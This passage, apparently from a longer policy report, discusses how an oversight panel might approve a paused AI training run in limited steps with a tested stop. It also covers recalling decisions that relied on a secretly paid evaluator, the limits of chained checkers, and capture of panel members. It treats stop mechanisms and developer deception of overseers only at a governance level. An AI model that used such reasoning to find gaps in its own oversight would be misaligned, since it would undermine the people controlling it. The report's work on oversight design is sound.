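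The panel refused the company's request to resume the whole run, but the same evidence might justify a smaller step. The panel could allow 30 days of training on computers with no internet connection, then require another vote. Suppose a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal if nobody intervenes, but only twice as bad if someone stops the run in time. If someone stops it in time in nine cases out of ten, a wrong approval is on average 3.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so odds of 4 to 1 that approval is right are enough. If someone stops it in time in only half of cases, the panel needs odds of 11 to 1. The panel's estimate of 17 to 1 would be high enough in both cases.

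This reasoning depends on the stop working when the reports were wrong, but a company that deceived the panel about the model may also have deceived it about the stop. The stop also can't undo some harm. If someone stole a copy of the model on the third day, ordering the company to delete the model won't recover that copy.

The approval should therefore expire unless the panel renews it, and renewal should require at least one source that the panel hasn't used before. If the same two evaluators send the same two reports every month, a 30-day approval is effectively permanent. The panel should also publish a plan for customers who depend on the system, so the developer can't argue at each renewal that it has become too important to stop.

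### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test for claims that someone is in control of an AI system. An answer must name a person who made the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. They would publish any answer that lacks one of these as a "non-answer".

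By this standard, OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a number but leaves the decision to "those teams" instead of a named person. Naming one person matters most at night or close to a launch, when each member of a group may expect someone else to act.

The panel can apply the same test to its own decisions. If it approves a limited run, the record might read as follows:

| Requirement | Entry in the panel's record |
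|---|---|
| Person | The chair signed the approval. The panel's engineer can stop the run without asking the company. |
| Date | The approval begins on 1 March and expires on 30 March. |
| Number | The red team made four objections, and one changed the terms. |
| Tested stop | The engineer halted the run in six minutes on 24 February, with the back-checker watching. |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stops is ambiguous, because a high number could mean either a vigilant supervisor or poor work earlier on. They also want companies to publish how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap between these two times can be a warning sign that developers are starting on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one, though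 the times don't show whether a system is safe.

A related proposal is especially useful for a paused run. Before the pause ends, the company publishes a list of what it must finish before resuming. If someone later decides to override that requirement, the company records who decided and why. Without such a list, a company under commercial pressure can decide that whatever it has finished by the deadline is enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that this still requires human judgment, because someone has to define the conditions and verify that the company has met them.

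Their proposals draw on older practices, such as bank supervision, but nobody has tested them on AI developers. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review, and the team drafted the paper with help from models made by four AI developers. They disclose both facts, which the panel's form would also cover.

### When a source is exposed

Suppose the engineer's check was favourable, the panel approved the full run at 38 to 1, and three months later an invoice shows that the company had secretly paid the evaluator. The panel now has to find out what else depends on that evaluator's work.

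Medicine has a well-documented version of this problem. Journals retract clinical trials when they discover fraud or serious error, but by then researchers may have combined the results with those of other trials in a review. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 reviews. They recalculated 3,902 of the reviews' analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Reviews with seriously distorted results had contributed evidence to 157 guideline documents for doctors, although Xu and colleagues did not establish how many recommendations would have changed.

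One review compared the side effects of a nausea drug with those of a placebo. Journals have retracted all eight trials it used to measure dizziness, which left it with no evidence on that question. A guideline citing the review called the safety of such drugs "well established".

Analyses with fewer trials were more likely to change when the retracted trials were removed. Oversight bodies often rely on only two or three reports, so their conclusions may be similarly vulnerable if one has to be discarded.

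To find every decision that used the source, staff search the provenance register for the evaluator, its employees and the AI tools it used. They should look beyond the report that exposed the problem. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* found that 32 of 9,323 reviews by Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, still analysed studies by authors with at least 24 retractions. A study should be checked if its author falsified others, though it may still be accurate. The panel should begin with everything the evaluator has produced since someone independent last confirmed its work. If the register is incomplete, staff may face the same difficulty as the CIA, whose review of the damage from its double agents never covered every report.

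Staff recall the reports from everyone who received a copy, including other regulators, and replace the old status with a plain statement such as "Withdrawn on 4 June because the developer secretly paid the evaluator." They do the same for summaries and briefings that quote the report. A notice on the panel's website isn't enough. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites research showing that more than 94% of citations made to biomedical papers after their retraction don't mention the retraction. Nearly two in five of the reviews that Xu and colleagues examined came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included.

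If a source turns out to be compromised, the panel should exclude it and retake the decisions that relied on it. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* notes that, under existing journal guidelines, reviews relying on retracted articles may themselves need correction or retraction. Yet *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected reviews were corrected. Nobody had a duty to reopen them by a certain date. A panel should set a deadline for retaking each affected decision and name the person responsible for doing so.

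European drug regulators offer a better model. In 2023 inspectors found irregular data at Synapse Labs, an Indian company that tested generic medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) checked what evidence each medicine would have without Synapse's data. Of more than 400 medicines, around 35 had enough other evidence to stay on the market, according to *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection of a CRO*. According to EMA's *Synapse*, the agency recommended suspending most of the others until their makers supplied new data. It did this even though it had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

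National authorities could postpone the suspension of a critical medicine for up to two years, but its maker had to supply new data within one year. A panel overseeing AI could similarly give a hospital time to replace a suspended system and supervise its use more closely until then. The drug companies could ask for a second review, which spared one more medicine from suspension. The whole process took about ten months from the request for a review to a binding decision. That is probably too slow for a training run, so the panel should have the power to suspend the run while it reconsiders.

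The panel still has the engineer's check and the university laboratory's report. But learning that the evaluator was controlled also gives the panel more reason to doubt the laboratory, because the same hidden party might have controlled both. The chance that someone controls the laboratory, before taking its report into account, rises from 24% to 37%. Without the evaluator's report, the odds of safety fall from 38 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The panel should suspend the run, or allow a limited one if it has tested the stop.

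A body that retakes a decision may reach the same result. About four in five of the analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated kept their direction and statistical significance. If possible, new members should retake the decision, since those who read the withdrawn report may still believe parts of it.

The panel should publish a list of the affected decisions, saying which ones changed and what it still doesn't know. California's expert group would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters. The panel could likewise publish a first notice within 48 hours and a full account later. It can withhold details that would show the next controller how to avoid detection.

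A hostile party may also forge an invoice to discredit an honest evaluator. A credible accusation should be enough for the panel to pause new decisions based on the evaluator's work. The panel should hear the evaluator's reply and have someone authenticate the invoice before it recalls old reports.

### Who vets the vetters?

A sceptic can object that if a back-checker examines the evaluator, someone has to examine the back-checker, and so on forever. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, writing, "There is no last checker, only the next one."

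The panel doesn't need a perfect last checker, though. Suppose an evaluator, a back-checker and an auditor each have an independent 20% chance of being controlled. The chance that all three are controlled is 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance that one party controls the whole chain, that rises to 5.8%, and adding a fourth checker exposed to the same party would reduce it only to 5.2%. So the panel should stop adding similar checkers fairly soon and look for one the suspected party can't reach.

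Several checkers can each review the panel separately instead of forming a chain. A court can review its decisions, journalists can compare its published reasons with its records, and the developer will be eager to find mistakes in a refusal. If their interests differ, none of them has to be more trustworthy than the panel. No procedure can stop an opponent who controls all of them.

### When checking stops decisions

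A body with this many safeguards may never decide anything. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American agencies took three years to change a single limit on fine-particle air pollution. They had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page introduction where the law asks for a "concise general statement". Each safeguard probably seemed reasonable when it was added, but together they made a small change slow.

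The illustration shows a less obvious form of paralysis. With its first two sources and a 5% chance of a hidden shared controller, the panel could never have approved, because even two "safe" reports give only 17 to 1. Before it opens a case, a panel should calculate whether any combination of reports could lead to approval. If none could, it has in effect banned the activity, and asking for evidence wastes everyone's time. If the panel added the engineer's check and approved only when all three sources reported "safe", about 88% of safe runs and 5% of unsafe ones would pass.

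Personal blame can also make members too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. If only approvals can ruin a member's career, she has a similar reason to refuse difficult cases. Reviewers should therefore examine refusals as well as approvals, and judge whether she considered the evidence and answered the objections, not only how the decision turned out.

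Caputo would let AI do more of the work, arguing that auditing an AI tool once and reusing the result across many decisions would take less effort than examining every decision. This could save a small panel a lot of time. But if someone has compromised the audit, the error spreads to every decision that reused it, much as a retracted trial's errors spread to the reviews that included it. A reused audit needs an expiry date and a complete list of the decisions that depend on it.

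The panel can also set expiry dates for its procedures. If a check has taken 200 hours over two years and has never changed a decision or caught a seeded test, members should have to argue for keeping it.

### When the members are captured

All these arrangements assume that most of the panel's members are honest. But a developer could offer a member a future job, befriend her, or persuade a minister to appoint the developer's supporters. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend fixed terms, declared interests, technical advice from outside the developer, and a waiting period before anyone leaves the supervisor to work for the developer. They admit that these rules reduce dependence but don't end it.

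Fixed terms also depend on the law. Caputo explains that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An American federal body can no longer count on that protection.

Drawing members at random for each case would make the oversight body harder to capture. Suppose it has 21 members, six of whom secretly favour the developer. If a panel of seven is drawn at random after the developer applies, those six will form a majority only about 6% of the time. If an official who favours the developer chooses the panel, he can give them a majority every time. A random draw won't help if the developer has already won over most of the 21.

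If approval takes four votes out of seven, a developer must capture four members to guarantee it. Requiring six votes would make approval harder to guarantee, but a rival could then block any system by capturing two members. A body worried about both risks should keep the simple majority and look for unusual patterns in the signed ballots over several years.

Captured members can do harm just by leaving a warning unanswered. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They don't suggest that anyone had captured the regulator, but in a case like that, capture would be hard to tell apart from ordinary caution. When a panel receives a serious warning and decides to do nothing, its members should record that decision, with their names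 and reasons, so that someone else can review it.
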